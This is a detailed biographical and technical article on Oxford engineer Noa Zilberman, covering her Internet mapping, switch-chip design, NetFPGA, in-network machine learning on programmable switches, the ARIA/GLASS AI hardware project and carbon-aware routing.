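# Noa Zilberman, computer networking researcher at Oxford

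## Education, chip design and the posts at Cambridge and Oxford

Noa Zilberman is a computer engineer who works on network hardware. She is Professor of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, where she leads the Computing Infrastructure Group, and a Fellow of Somerville College. The University of Oxford's *Noa Zilberman* page lists research interests that range from switch architecture and memory management to sustainable computing and systems for AI. She spent roughly fifteen years in industry, mostly designing switch chips, before she moved to Cambridge in about 2013 and to Oxford in 2020.

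Computers on a network exchange data in packets, small blocks that each carry a destination address. A switch receives packets and forwards each one towards its destination. A data centre is a building that houses large numbers of computers and the switches that connect them. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so they can build and test a hardware design without paying for a new chip. An accelerator is a chip specialised for the calculations that AI models need.

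### Song charts and Internet maps at Tel Aviv

Zilberman earned her BSc, MSc and PhD in electrical engineering at Tel Aviv University, the first two magna cum laude according to the University of Cambridge's *Bio* page. She first encountered AI during her master's. In the University of Oxford's *Noa Zilberman* profile, part of a series on women in AI, she recalled that she and a colleague used data from a file-sharing site to predict which songs would do well on the US Billboard charts.

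Koenigstein, Shavitt and Zilberman (2009), in *Predicting Billboard Success Using Data-Mining in P2P Networks*, worked from search queries rather than downloads. The queries came from Gnutella, at that time the most popular file-sharing network, which people used mainly to pirate music. There were 185,598,176 of them, all from the United States, and they dated from 7 January to 27 July 2007. (Koenigstein and colleagues give the length of the collection once as 23 weeks and once as 30; the dates fit the longer figure better.)

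Each week they ranked the search strings by frequency to build a piracy chart of at least 2,000 entries, which they matched to Billboard by exact song title. For each song, they computed the correlation between its positions on the two charts over the weeks it appeared on both. A value of 1 means the positions rose and fell together, and 0 means no relation. For 135 songs on the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart, the average correlation was 0.67 and the median 0.82. When they compared each week's searches with the *following* week's Hot 100, the average rose to 0.76 and the median to 0.89.

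The "very strong correlation (0.88-0.89)" in the abstract refers to this second median and the matching one for Billboard's digital sales chart. Because these are medians, many songs fitted less well. When the team paired songs with the searches for a different song, the average correlation was -0.006, so the effect is real and not just a result of all hits climbing and then fading. The one-week lead is harder to judge because some of it is just Billboard's delay. Billboard compiled each chart from sales and airplay over the ten days before publication.

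They fitted a decision tree to 200 songs, testing it each time on songs it had not trained on. The tree had a single split, at one query in a thousand, and a linear formula on each side. Below the split, the predicted peak position is 58.96 minus 73,390.57 times the song's share of all queries, so a song with 0.03% of the queries is predicted to peak at about 37th place. The average error was 18 places, which is a lot on a chart of 100. The model was better at predicting broad bands. Of the 53 songs it put in the top 20, 43 got there, a precision of 81.1%. Adding the song's debut position on Billboard cut the average error to about 15 places. Every one of these songs had already entered the chart, so the model separated big hits from small ones, which is easier than finding hits among everything that record companies release.

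Yuval Shavitt, a co-author of the Billboard paper, supervised both the master's and the doctorate. The Oxford profile gives the subject of the doctorate as the evolution of the Internet, but most of the thesis, *The Internet PoP Level Graph* (Zilberman, 2013), is about making an accurate map of the Internet, which has to be done before its evolution can be studied. A map that shows every individual address is far too detailed to make sense of, while one that shows only the autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet, doesn't distinguish a network that spans a continent from one that serves a small community. Zilberman mapped a level in between, the point of presence, or PoP, which is a group of routers (the devices that pass packets from one network to another) in the same autonomous system and the same building or campus.

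The measurements came from DIMES, a Tel Aviv project in which Zilberman worked as a researcher. DIMES ran software agents in many places to send out traceroutes, probes that list the routers on the way to a destination and the delay to each. Her method identified PoPs by the pattern of links between router addresses. It then located each PoP by pooling the entries for its addresses in several geolocation databases, which match Internet addresses to places. *A Structural Approach for PoP Geo-Location* (Feldman, Shavitt and Zilberman, 2012) had presented the method the year before, and *The Internet Geographical PoP Level Maps* (Shavitt and Zilberman, 2012) had presented the resulting maps.

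Zilberman could also use the maps to check the databases, since all the addresses in a PoP share one location. She grouped close to 100,000 addresses and concluded that commercial vendors' claims of high accuracy were questionable. Academic tools that estimate distance from delay also had large errors. She then wrote an algorithm that starts with the PoPs whose locations are most certain and uses them to correct the less certain ones step by step. She reported that it gave better results than the databases.

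It is less clear how complete the maps were. Zilberman acknowledged that nobody could check a worldwide map in full, because operators keep the details of their PoPs confidential. She also reported a comparison by Rasti and colleagues, who had inferred PoPs from where an operator's customers live. For 80% of the networks they compared, their list included everything DIMES had found. That suggests DIMES missed some PoPs, although on average only 41% of the locations they inferred matched the operators' published maps.

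Schneider and colleagues based a study of attacks on Internet infrastructure on the maps from the thesis. They estimated that cutting the power to 12% of PoPs and 10% of power stations would affect 90% of the network's integrity. At the end of the thesis, Zilberman studied the Internet's evolution. She compared the number of PoPs in countries and cities with population, economic output and Internet use, and in the United States also with television markets and sports teams. She called this the foundation for a forecasting model but did not claim to have built one. DIMES later closed when its funding ended.

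### Designing switch chips

Zilberman had a job throughout her doctoral work, and in her thesis she thanks her colleagues at Dune Networks for letting her finish it in parallel. Indermitte (2021) traced her industrial career in *Community Member Profile*, written for the Open Networking Foundation, which promotes open-source network software. Her career began at Chromatis Networks, a start-up where she designed circuit boards. Chromatis built systems that combined packet switching with cells, which are blocks of fixed size, and time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection a regular time slot on the line. Lucent bought the company and later closed it.

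Zilberman then joined Dune Networks, a "fabless" company that designed chips for high-end network equipment and left their manufacture to other firms. Broadcom, a much larger chip company, bought Dune in 2009, and the product line is now called StrataDNX. Zilberman worked at Dune and then Broadcom for about 12 years in total. She managed the hardware department, then became a chip architect, and finally a Senior Principal chip architect in Broadcom's Network Switching group.

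According to the University of Oxford's *Noa Zilberman, Computing Infrastructure group* page, Zilberman led the hardware development of the first 100 Gbps traffic manager and the architecture of the BCM88670 chip, better known as Jericho, which was her last project at Broadcom.

A traffic manager handles congestion inside a switch. Packets for the same outgoing link often arrive faster than the link can carry them. The traffic manager holds the surplus in memory, sorts it into queues, picks the packet that goes next and discards packets when the memory fills up. It also enforces the operator's rules, such as sending voice calls ahead of file downloads or holding each customer to an agreed rate. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 672 bits on the wire, counting the gap before the next one, so at 100 Gbps (a hundred billion bits a second) nearly 149 million packets can arrive every second.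 The device then has under seven billionths of a second to write one packet to memory, read another out and keep its records of every queue correct.

This background shaped Zilberman's later research. She knew firsthand what a commercial switch chip can and cannot do, which many academics who write programs for switches don't know. "Combining P4 with switch-architecture knowledge really makes a difference," she told Indermitte, referring to a programming language for specifying how network devices process packets.

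Zilberman left industry in about 2013. Indermitte wrote in July 2021 that she had made the move about eight years earlier, and the University of Cambridge's *News, Talks and Events* page lists a NetFPGA training camp in Poznań in May 2013 among her events. In the University of Oxford profile, she explains that she had had enough: "I wanted the freedom to explore what I wanted to explore." She wanted to look for the best solution to a problem without having to fit it to a company's constraints. The profile places this decision directly after the takeovers of the two start-ups, but she stayed for about four years after Broadcom bought Dune.

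### NetFPGA

At Cambridge, Zilberman joined the team behind NetFPGA and became the project's chief architect. NetFPGA lets researchers test ideas such as a new kind of switch in hardware without making a chip, which costs more than a university group can pay. Software simulations on an ordinary computer are usually too slow to show how a design would behave under full load. NetFPGA provides a circuit board with an FPGA, memory and network ports that plugs into a standard PC. Researchers write their design as code and load it onto the FPGA, and the resulting device handles packets as fast as the link delivers them.

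In *The Flexible Open-Source Networking Platform*, Zilberman (2014) listed four elements of the platform: the board, the tools and reference designs, the projects that users contribute, and the community. The reference designs include a working network card, switch and router, so a student can change one part of a router and leave the rest alone.

By 2014 the existing research boards, the latest of which was the NetFPGA-10G from 2010, had fallen behind the equipment in large data centres. In *NetFPGA SUME* (2014), Zilberman wrote with Yury Audzevich and Andrew Moore of Cambridge and Adam Covington of Stanford that data centre networks had grown so quickly that researchers could no longer afford many of their components. Their new board, SUME, could run at 100 Gbps as a network card, switch, firewall or test instrument.

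*Toward Research Commodity 100Gb/s*, a set of slides by Zilberman, Audzevich and colleagues (2014), lists SUME's main parts as a large Xilinx FPGA, a small amount of very fast memory, 8 gigabytes of slower memory, and four network ports. The ports run at 10 Gbps each, so together they carry only 40 Gbps. The rest of the capacity comes from 18 additional serial links of 13.1 Gbps each, about 236 Gbps in raw terms, which users can wire to further ports or to other boards. SUME can also run without a PC. Zilberman, Audzevich and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the platform at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, and argued in *NetFPGA* that researchers can validate a new idea for data centres only on equipment comparable to what the largest data centres use.

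Zilberman also taught NetFPGA at camps and tutorials, including a 2015 course at the Technion in Israel and a 2017 tutorial at UCLA, and contributed to the software that lets P4 programs run on it. Audzevich had left Cambridge by February 2016, and Zilberman kept working with the project after she left too. In *NetFPGA PLUS Release 1.0.0*, Moore (2021) credited Yuta Tokusashi with leading the work on the next version and thanked Zilberman for "expert guidance" on many of its critical problems.

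In April 2019 the project won the systems award of SOSR, a research symposium on software-defined networking (controlling a network's switches from separate software). In its notice of the award, Moore's team reported over 1,200 users at more than 300 universities and over 3,500 cards in use. These self-reported figures are hard to reconcile with the NetFPGA site's figure of just over 150 groups using the platform.

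Many people share the award. Stanford developed NetFPGA for teaching in 2002, more than a decade before Zilberman joined the project. Its most famous contribution also came early, when it served as the reference hardware for OpenFlow, the protocol that set off interest in software-defined networking, until companies released their own products. The SUME board and the move to programmable devices came during Zilberman's time. By 2019 NetFPGA was the only open-source hardware that could run P4 programs.

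### Fellowships, Oxford and the change of title

From 2016 to 2019 Zilberman held both a Leverhulme Early Career Fellowship and an Isaac Newton Research Fellowship. She became a junior research fellow at Wolfson College, Cambridge, in 2017 and an Affiliated Lecturer at the university in 2018. The University of Oxford's *Prof Noa Zilberman Professional Activities* page lists both of these posts as ending in 2020, while the older University of Cambridge page lists them as ending in 2019. The difference is minor because she joined Oxford in January 2020.

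She joined Oxford as an Associate Professor of Engineering Science. She is also Fellow and Tutor in Engineering at Somerville College, according to the college's *Noa Zilberman* page. The department's current page gives her present title as "Professor of Engineering Science". Other sources differ, mostly because some of them are old.

Zilberman most likely became a full professor between October 2024 and October 2025. The date has to be inferred because people at Oxford often address associate professors as "Professor". Somerville College's *Somerville Professor Named Alan Turing Fellow and Receives MPLS Teaching Award* (2024), for example, calls her "Professor Zilberman" but gives her post as Associate Professor of Engineering Science, as of March 2024. That October, the Oxford University Gazette (2024) listed the academics who had newly gained the full title, including four Professors of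 Engineering Science, and Zilberman was not among them. A year later, University of Oxford's *'Outstanding' Oxford University researchers awarded Philip Leverhulme Prizes* (2025) gives her title as Professor and that of a colleague listed next to her as Associate Professor.

Her honours have also moved from networking towards computing infrastructure more broadly. N2Women, an organisation for women in networking research on whose board she had served, named her a Rising Star in 2018. The Communications Society of the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, made her a Distinguished Lecturer for 2023 and 2024. An Oxford impact award in 2023 recognised work including research on sustainable computing that had led to recommendations for standards and policy, according to the university's *MPLS Division Impact Awards 2023* (2023). In early 2024 she received a university award for research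 supervision and became one of 51 new Fellows of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

Zilberman's largest award is the £100,000 Philip Leverhulme Prize, which she won in October 2025. The Leverhulme Trust gave the prize to five engineers that year, and winners may spend the money on anything that advances their research. She said she would put it towards making communications infrastructure more resilient and sustainable. The University of Oxford listed her current work as cheaper AI systems, sustainable computing, and machine-learning models that run inside network devices.

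## Running computation inside network switches

In-network computing means running part of an application on the network devices that already carry its traffic. An ordinary switch only forwards packets, but a switch used this way might also answer a database query from a copy of the data in its own memory, so the query never reaches a server. Zilberman has worked on in-network computing since she was at Cambridge, and much of that work deals with the hard problem of running trained machine-learning models in a switch.

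She defined the term in an article for the blog Computer Architecture Today, and her definition excludes any added equipment. An accelerator that an operator attaches to the network doesn't count, because it takes up space and draws power even when idle. A server's network card does count, since traffic passes through it anyway, but offloading work to the card gains less than offloading it to a switch. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues note in *IIsy* (2022) that a card has more memory to spare than a switch but handles only part of the network's traffic and saves less power.

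### The match-action pipeline

Manufacturers used to fix what a switch could do. A programmable switch runs code that its user writes, usually in the P4 language.

A P4 program starts with a parser, which extracts the fields it needs from the front of the packet, such as the destination address or the port number. (A port number identifies the application a packet belongs to, such as 443 for secure web traffic, and is unrelated to the sockets on the switch.) The fields then pass through a row of stages that hold match-action tables. Each table compares a field with its stored entries and performs the action listed for the match. In plain forwarding, the field is the destination address and the action is to pick an output. An action can also attach a short code that travels with the packet to later stages. At the end, a deparser puts the packet back together.

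The stages work like an assembly line. Each one handles a different packet at the same time, and the packets all move forward together. This lets a single switch process more than 10 billion packets a second, according to slides by Zilberman (2024). It also severely limits what the programmer can do, because a packet can't wait for a stage to finish a longer computation or return to an earlier stage.

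Zheng and Zilberman give typical limits for a switch chip in *In-Network Machine Learning*. The chip has a pipeline of perhaps 12 or 20 stages and some hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) of memory. It can add and compare numbers, but it doesn't support general multiplication, floating-point numbers or loops. A program can send a packet through the pipeline a second time, but this reduces throughput. Most machine-learning models depend on multiplication, so a switch seems poorly suited to running them.

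### Turning a decision tree into tables

Decision trees are the easiest models to move to a switch because they only make comparisons. A tree sorts an item by running yes-or-no tests on its features, which are the properties the model uses. Xiong and Zilberman (2019), in *Do Switches Dream of Machine Learning?*, used one table per feature, plus a last table that combines the results, instead of one stage per level of the tree. With one stage per level, a deep tree needs more stages than a switch has.

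For example, an invented decision tree could sort packets from household devices by packet size and port number. It first tests whether a packet is under 200 bytes. If so, the tree labels it "sensor" if the port is below 1024 and "other" if not. Packets of 200 to 999 bytes are labelled "audio" if the port is below 5000 and "other" if not. Packets of 1,000 bytes or more are labelled "video".

This tree compares the size only with 200 and 1,000, so a packet of 300 bytes and one of 900 look the same to it. The switch therefore only needs to know which range the size falls in. One table turns the size into a code (0, 1 or 2), another turns the port into a code (A, B or C), and the last table maps each pair of codes to a class:

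| | A: port below 1024 | B: port 1024 to 4999 | C: port 5000 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: under 200 bytes | sensor | other | other |
| 1: 200 to 999 bytes | audio | audio | other |
| 2: 1,000 bytes or more | video | video | video |

A 600-byte packet for port 443 gets the codes 1 and A, so it is classified as audio. Walking down the tree would have taken three tests, each dependent on the one before. With the tables, the size and port lookups don't depend on each other, and a third lookup uses their codes to classify the packet. A tree with twenty levels that still used only size and port would need longer tables, but still only three.

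The drawback is memory use, because the last table may have to cover every combination of codes. This example has nine combinations, but ten features with four ranges each would give 4<sup>10</sup>, a little over a million.

Tables can also replace multiplication. A support vector machine, or SVM, separates classes by the sign of a sum such as *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*. Training fixes the weights *w*, so a table can store the product for each value of *x* and the switch only has to add. The naive Bayes model multiplies probabilities, so Zilberman's group stored their logarithms, which turns the product P(*y*) × P(*x*₁|*y*) × P(*x*₂|*y*) into the sum log P(*y*) + log P(*x*₁|*y*) + log P(*x*₂|*y*). The predicted class is the *y* with the largest sum.

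### The first test, on smart-home traffic

The 2019 paper came out of Zhaoqi Xiong's MPhil project, according to the Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology (2019). (The University of Oxford profile presents it among projects that began with undergraduates.)

Xiong and Zilberman mapped four kinds of machine-learning model and tested them on recorded traffic from smart-home devices. The models sorted packets into static devices (such as power plugs), sensors, audio, video and "others". They used 11 features from the packet headers, excluding device addresses, which never change and so could have revealed the device type. A decision tree with 11 levels reached an accuracy of 0.94. Removing each level lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points, and the five-level tree run on a NetFPGA SUME board reached about 0.85. The board classified packets exactly as the trained model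 did and handled traffic at the full rate of its four 10 Gbps ports. Each packet took 2.62 microseconds, about the same as in NetFPGA designs without machine learning.

The accuracy of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because about 73% of the packets in the training data were "others", and a program that always gave that answer would be right about as often. Xiong and Zilberman wanted to know whether a trained tree would still work when translated into tables and run at full speed, not to find the best classifier. They found that it does work, but left commercial switch chips, which are more restrictive than an FPGA, for later.

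### IIsy and Planter

They called their prototype IIsy, short for "In-network Inference made easy". The 2022 version ran on Tofino, Intel's programmable switch chip, in a switch with 64 ports of 100 Gbps. Changgang Zheng of Oxford was now the lead author, and Shay Vargaftik and Yaniv Ben-Itzhak of VMware Research had joined. The three have since worked with Zilberman on most of this research, including the survey *In-Network Machine Learning Using Programmable Network Devices*, by Zheng, Hong and colleagues.

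The new version could run random forests, in which many trees vote on the answer. Ten trees using the same five features would need fifty feature tables if each tree had its own set. In IIsy, the trees share five tables, and each table entry holds one code per tree.

A forest that fits on a switch is still small, so Zheng and colleagues paired it with a large one on a server. The switch uses its forest's answer if the confidence level is above a threshold; otherwise it sends the packet to the server. They tested this on UNSW-NB15, a dataset of normal traffic mixed with attacks, using a 200-tree forest on the server. At a threshold of 0.7, the switch handled 84.5% of the traffic, and the error rate was 1.03%, compared with 0.49% for the server alone.

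So the servers do less than a fifth of their original work, but errors roughly double. The switch lets through traffic it classifies as normal and sends anything suspicious to the server, so most of the extra errors should be missed attacks. Whether the reduced server load is worth it depends on how much harm those attacks could do.

In finance, the main appeal of running computation inside switches is speed. On a set of trades released by the trading firm Jane Street, the switch caught 23.9% of the "strong buy or sell" cases at a threshold of 0.5, and the overall error rate was 25.5% instead of 24.4%. At a more cautious threshold of 0.66, the switch caught only 3.25% of those cases.

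IIsy ran as fast as plain forwarding on all 64 ports. Operators can retrain a model without editing the P4 program, since only the table entries change. An update took from 50 milliseconds for a small model to several seconds for a large one.

Planter automates the whole job. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Automating In-Network Machine Learning*, describe a tool that takes a dataset and a configuration file, trains the model, converts it to tables, writes and compiles the P4 code, loads it onto the device and tests it. For small models, the conversion took under ten seconds. Planter supports eleven types of model and, where it can, puts all the feature tables side by side in one stage. It also let the team compare different ways of mapping the same model. These are their results for medium-sized models on UNSW-NB15:

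| Model | Accuracy after conversion | Same model on a server | Stages on Tofino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, one table per feature | 99.40% | 99.40% | 4 |
| Decision tree, level by level | 99.40% | 99.40% | 13 (does not fit) |
| Random forest, shared feature tables | 99.37% | 99.38% | 5 |
| Random forest, level by level | 99.38% | 99.38% | 77 (does not fit) |
| SVM | 97.31% | 99.23% | 9 |
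| K-nearest neighbours | 87.51% | 99.30% | 1 |
| Neural network | 98.33% | 99.25% | does not fit |

The benefit of the table method is clearest in the two random forests, which are almost equally accurate, though one needs 77 stages and the other needs 5. Every model that fitted on Tofino ran at the switch's full 6.4 Tbps. When the team combined the models with a complete switching program, latency rose by less than 4.7%.

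The accuracy figures need some caution, though. For attack detection, Zheng and colleagues used source and destination addresses as features, which Xiong and Zilberman had deliberately avoided doing. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from a few machines, a decision tree can score well just by learning their addresses, which won't help it detect a new attacker.

Planter also runs on P4Pi, a teaching platform built on the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that costs less than $100. P4Pi came out of the P4 Education Workgroup, which Zilberman has co-chaired since 2018 with Robert Soulé of Yale. She told Indermitte that cost had kept P4 out of many universities, and that software simulations "lack realism and do not excite students like actual hardware". In the Planter tests, P4Pi forwarded 64 Mbps, a hundred-thousandth of the Tofino switch's rate, but students can use it to run the same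 kind of program on a real device.

### When the network saves power

Network operators had a more basic doubt about whether the speed was worth the cost of the extra electricity. Yuta Tokusashi led a 2019 study, *The case for in-network computing on demand*, with Huynh Tu Dang, Fernando Pedone, Soulé and Zilberman. They wrote that people would dismiss the field as "yet another academic exercise" unless it could justify its costs. Dang, Pedone and Soulé also worked with Zilberman on P4xos, which uses network devices to run Paxos, a protocol that lets several machines agree on a decision.

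In slides for *The Case For In-network Computing On-demand*, Tokusashi (2019) illustrated the result with LaKe, a key-value store (a simple database that returns the value stored under a key). LaKe keeps popular values in the memory of an FPGA network card and passes other queries to software on the server. The software alone used less power at low load, but LaKe used less at high load.

This is because the card draws power whether or not any queries arrive, while the server's consumption climbs with each query. If the card adds a fixed *P* watts and saves *E* joules per query, it reduces total power use above *P*/*E* queries a second. For example, a hypothetical card that adds 20 watts and saves 0.2 millijoules per query has a threshold of 100,000 queries a second. The threshold therefore varies by application and device. It should be much lower on a switch that is forwarding traffic anyway.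 In her Computer Architecture Today article, Zilberman put the overhead there at several percent of the switch's power.

The team's solution was a system that monitors either the server's power use or the traffic at the card, runs the service in the network when demand is high and returns it to software when demand drops. According to the abstract on the University of Cambridge's talks site, an FPGA at best does 100 times as much work per watt as server software, and a switch chip 1,000 times as much.

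According to the University of Oxford profile, a single in-network machine-learning device can save about 1 GWh of electricity a year when it replaces several server racks. The profile cites no study and gives no calculation, and the IIsy and Planter papers report no annual electricity savings. A gigawatt-hour a year is a constant 114 kilowatts, or about six racks if each draws 20 kilowatts. A thousandfold gain per watt would reduce that to about 114 watts, so the figure is consistent with the best case from 2019. To save that much, the switch would have to take over all the work of racks that run year-round, and the operator would have to turn those racks off. In the hybrid version of IIsy, 15.5% of the traffic still went to a server. The 1 GWh figure is therefore better treated as an upper-end illustration than as a measured saving.

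### Objections and rival designs

Networking researchers also had reservations. In *When Should The Network Be The Computer?*, Ports and Nelson (2019) accepted that the performance gains were sometimes enormous but warned that the devices have scarce resources and are hard to deploy well. Zheng and Zilberman reply that basic networking often uses only half of a programmable switch's resources, leaving the rest for a model.

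Trees lose almost no accuracy when converted to run on a switch, but some other models lose a lot. In the Planter tests, the SVM's accuracy fell from 95% to 59% on CICIDS 2017, another attack dataset. Trees are therefore the sensible choice, and IIsy's server backup covers many of the cases where a small forest's prediction has low confidence.

Model size is harder to overcome. One approach from Zilberman's group, DINC, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, spreads a program over several network devices. This helps with larger forests, but switches are still poorly suited to large neural networks. Encryption is another limit, because a switch can't extract features from data it can't decrypt. For models that use packet contents, Zheng and colleagues assume that something else has already decrypted the traffic.

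The approach also depends on particular hardware, so its usefulness is limited by the supply of programmable switches. IIsy ran on both NetFPGA and Tofino, and adding support for a new device to Planter takes under a thousand lines of code. But Planter dropped the SUME board because the board had reached the end of its life, and the team tested Planter on only one switch chip, Tofino.

Swamy, Rucker and colleagues (2022) take the opposite approach in *Taurus* and change the chip, arguing that tables are the wrong tool for machine learning. They calculate that a typical neural-network layer needs 72 multiplications and 144 additions. Tofino performs 12 operations per stage, so the layer would fill 18 stages even if the chip could multiply. They also note that the SVM in the 2019 paper needed eight more tables than a plain switch, though they picked the most resource-intensive of that paper's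 four models; the decision tree needed three more.

Taurus adds a block of small arithmetic units to the pipeline, with tables before it to prepare the features and tables after it to act on the result. Swamy and colleagues estimate that the largest version would add 3.8% to the chip's area and 2.8% to its power, and that models would add 122 nanoseconds of latency on average. For their example network, the weights take up 5.6 kilobytes, where equivalent table rules could take 12 megabytes. Taurus is the better way to run a neural network in a switch on technical merits, but nobody could buy a switch with it built in. Swamy and colleagues tested the idea by connecting an FPGA to an ordinary programmable switch, and the area figures come from a chip design that they had not manufactured. IIsy doesn't run neural networks, but it works on switches that operators can already buy.

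More recent critics accept the use of ordinary switches but object to the size of the tables. Zhu, Chen and Kim, who work at the University of Virginia and are not part of Zilberman's group, report in *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (2025) that IIsy's method would need more than 300 billion table entries for a tree trained on ten features of a handwritten-digit dataset. This seems hard to reconcile with the work of Zheng and colleagues, who fitted a tree with up to 60 features on Tofino. The difference is probably due to the number of ranges per feature, since these numbers are multiplied together to give the number of combinations. Fourteen ranges on each of ten features give almost 300 billion combinations.

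Zhu and colleagues also find DINC hard to use, because developers must write P4 and split up the program by hand. Their system, ACORN, takes a trained Python model and does the rest automatically. It returns to using one stage per level of the tree, the layout Xiong and Zilberman had set out to avoid, but compensates by continuing the tree on the next switch. The packet carries a record of the branches taken so far. This allows trees with up to 60 features and 32 levels, and operators can change models without reloading the switches.

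In exchange, ACORN takes up more stages and more switches, and users must send it their data in specially formatted packets. This loses some of the original appeal of classifying traffic that was already passing through the switch. ACORN also handles only decision trees, random forests and SVMs, so at the end of 2025 this work on unmodified switches was still focused on fitting in larger versions of the same classical models.

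## The cost and energy of AI infrastructure

Besides models small enough to fit inside a switch, Zilberman works on the infrastructure behind large language models, which fill data centres with accelerators. When the University of Oxford asked her for its profile whether this infrastructure is sustainable, she answered, "Currently it's not," because AI systems need more electricity than is available. According to the profile, a single AI server rack the size of a fridge could by 2027 have the same peak demand as 65 homes.

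She also thinks access to AI is unequal. Only a handful of companies can run the infrastructure for frontier AI (the most capable models), which she attributes to scarce equipment as well as price. She says access also depends on where the systems are and whether people have the skills to use them, so cheaper hardware would solve only part of the problem.

Financial cost, energy and carbon emissions are easy to confuse. Financial cost is the money spent on chips, buildings and electricity. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Carbon emissions are energy multiplied by carbon intensity, the grams of CO₂ released to produce each kWh, which varies by place and hour. A cheaper chip may use as much electricity as a more expensive one, and moving a job to a region with more wind power cuts its carbon emissions without reducing its energy use. Making hardware also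 emits carbon, known as "embodied" carbon.

### The communication bottleneck

Large models need many accelerators because they don't fit on one. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100 accelerator holds 80. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate that storing the model takes at least 13 H100s, and storing what training requires, including the corrections to each parameter, takes 102. Finishing the training in 60 days would take about 18,500, and Meta reported using more than 16,000.

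These chips must keep exchanging data. If each chip trains its own copy of the model on different examples, the chips must regularly combine their corrections. If each holds different layers, it passes its results to the next chip. Engineers can also split a single layer across several chips, but then no chip can start the next layer until they have exchanged their partial results. Xu and colleagues single out this last arrangement as especially sensitive to delay.

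Suppose a training step consists of 60 milliseconds of calculation followed by 40 milliseconds of waiting for data. Chips that calculate twice as fast shorten the step from 100 milliseconds to 70, but they spend more than half of that time waiting. This communication bottleneck gets worse as chips improve, unless the interconnect (the links between chips) improves too.

Links within a chip or board are fast but reach few chips. An ordinary data centre network reaches thousands, but its data passes through shared network cards and several switches. Xu and colleagues compare eleven families of interconnect that aim for a middle ground between the two, including designs from Nvidia, Google and Huawei's rivals in China. Much of the industry is therefore working on the same problem as Zilberman's group.

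### The ARIA project

In October 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, announced twelve projects that would share about £50 million. Training the largest models cost over £100 million at the time, and ARIA aimed to cut the hardware cost of training by more than a thousandfold (*A deep dive on Scaling Compute*, 2024).

Zilberman leads one of the twelve, originally called "Scalable AI Systems". The plan was to fit all the compute needed to train a frontier model on a single computer card carrying hundreds of accelerators, according to the University of Oxford's *New, ARIA-backed project aims to unlock radically cheaper AI hardware*. Her co-leaders in the team of 16 were Amro Awad, who works on memory; Martin Booth, who led the photonics side; Nick McKeown; Dominic O'Brien, who works on optoelectronics; and Patrick Salter. The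 university's *Large ARIA grant will help Oxford engineers revolutionise the architecture of AI* adds that the chips would communicate by light travelling through glass.

ARIA's *Scaling Compute* page describes the programme's other networking project, a plan by the company Alphawave Semi to connect tens of thousands of accelerators up to 150 metres apart. Zilberman's team instead wants to bring the accelerators closer together to shorten the distance data travels.

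Booth said that if the team solved the bottleneck, "even small companies and university researchers" could afford to train frontier models. This looks very hard, because 500 accelerators could match Meta's 16,000 H100s only if each did the work of 32. Better links can't achieve that alone, since they only recover the time chips now spend waiting. The accelerators would also have to be much faster, or the training much more efficient.

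By December 2026 the project was called GLASS and its aim had changed to inference, which means running a model after training. The University of Oxford's *GLASS* page describes hundreds to thousands of accelerators in one server, at a thousandth of the cost. Inference is a more plausible use for a machine of that size, given that 13 H100s can hold a model that took thousands to train. McKeown is no longer on the team list. Dan Rogers and Konstantina Vogiatzaki, who both work on cooling, have joined. Their expertise is relevant because 500 accelerators, at an assumed 700 watts each, would put 350 kilowatts of heat into one server.

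The thousandfold reduction is still a target. The team has announced no complete system and no measured cut in cost. It writes that "most of our work is still under wraps," and the five papers it lists for 2026 address parts of the problem, such as accelerator memory, optical components and ways to detect wasted hardware capacity.

The target is also hard to define. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes the aim as reducing the cost of *running* large-scale AI, and acknowledges that the programme has had to deal with "moving targets" as commercial systems improve. If those systems became ten times cheaper in the meantime, a machine at a thousandth of the 2024 cost would be only a hundred times cheaper than its competitors. ARIA also warns that a gain in one component can disappear once engineers put that component into a full rack. It has committed another £50 million to a laboratory that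 tests new hardware in working systems.

Energy use might not fall as far as cost. The Oxford profile describes the goal as cutting both "cost and power" by three orders of magnitude, but the project's own page gives the 1/1000 figure only for cost and lists a "significant power reduction" without a number. Widening access is partly meant to increase use, and if cheaper AI led people to use much more of it, total energy consumption could even rise.

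### Routing by carbon

Zilberman's research on carbon has mostly been about the networks that carry Internet traffic. Network operators assign a weight to each link, and a router normally sends data along the path with the lowest total weight. In *Exploring the Benefits of Carbon-Aware Routing* (2023), Sawsan El-Zahr of Oxford, Paul Gunning of the British telecoms company BT, and Zilberman replaced those weights with measures of energy and carbon.

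The network route that uses the least energy may not emit the least carbon. Scotland gets most of its electricity from wind and water, while London relies more on gas. In an invented example, a path through London uses 1 kWh at 300 grams of CO₂ per kWh, and a detour through Scotland uses 1.5 kWh at 50 grams per kWh. The detour uses 50% more energy but emits 75 grams of CO₂ instead of 300.

This arithmetic assumes that a router uses much less power when it has less traffic. But in *From Measurement to Emissions*, El-Zahr and Zilberman measured three switches and found that they drew between 72% and 83% of their maximum power while idle. One used 180 watts at full load and 134 with no traffic, so diverting a full load away from it would save only 46 watts unless the operator also turned it off.

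In simulations of BT's network, rerouting alone cut daytime emissions by at most 3.71%. El-Zahr and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm, CATE, that also turns off links. It picks a link with little traffic and high emissions, checks that the network would stay connected and have enough capacity without it, and keeps it off if total emissions fall. CATE cut emissions by up to 17.96% on BT's network, where it could turn off up to 32% of links by day. On GEANT, a European research network with fewer spare links, the reduction was 9.68%.

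Even these results depend on the simulated routers using only about an eighth of their maximum power when idle, and the savings shrank when the team raised that share. There was less scope to reroute evening traffic because most of it was video and similar content from a nearby cache, often one hop away, with no alternative route. El Zahr and colleagues concluded that replacing routers with ones that use less power when idle would do more than rerouting. The work won an Internet Research Task Force prize in 2024, according to El Zahr, Gunning and Zilberman's *CATE* page.

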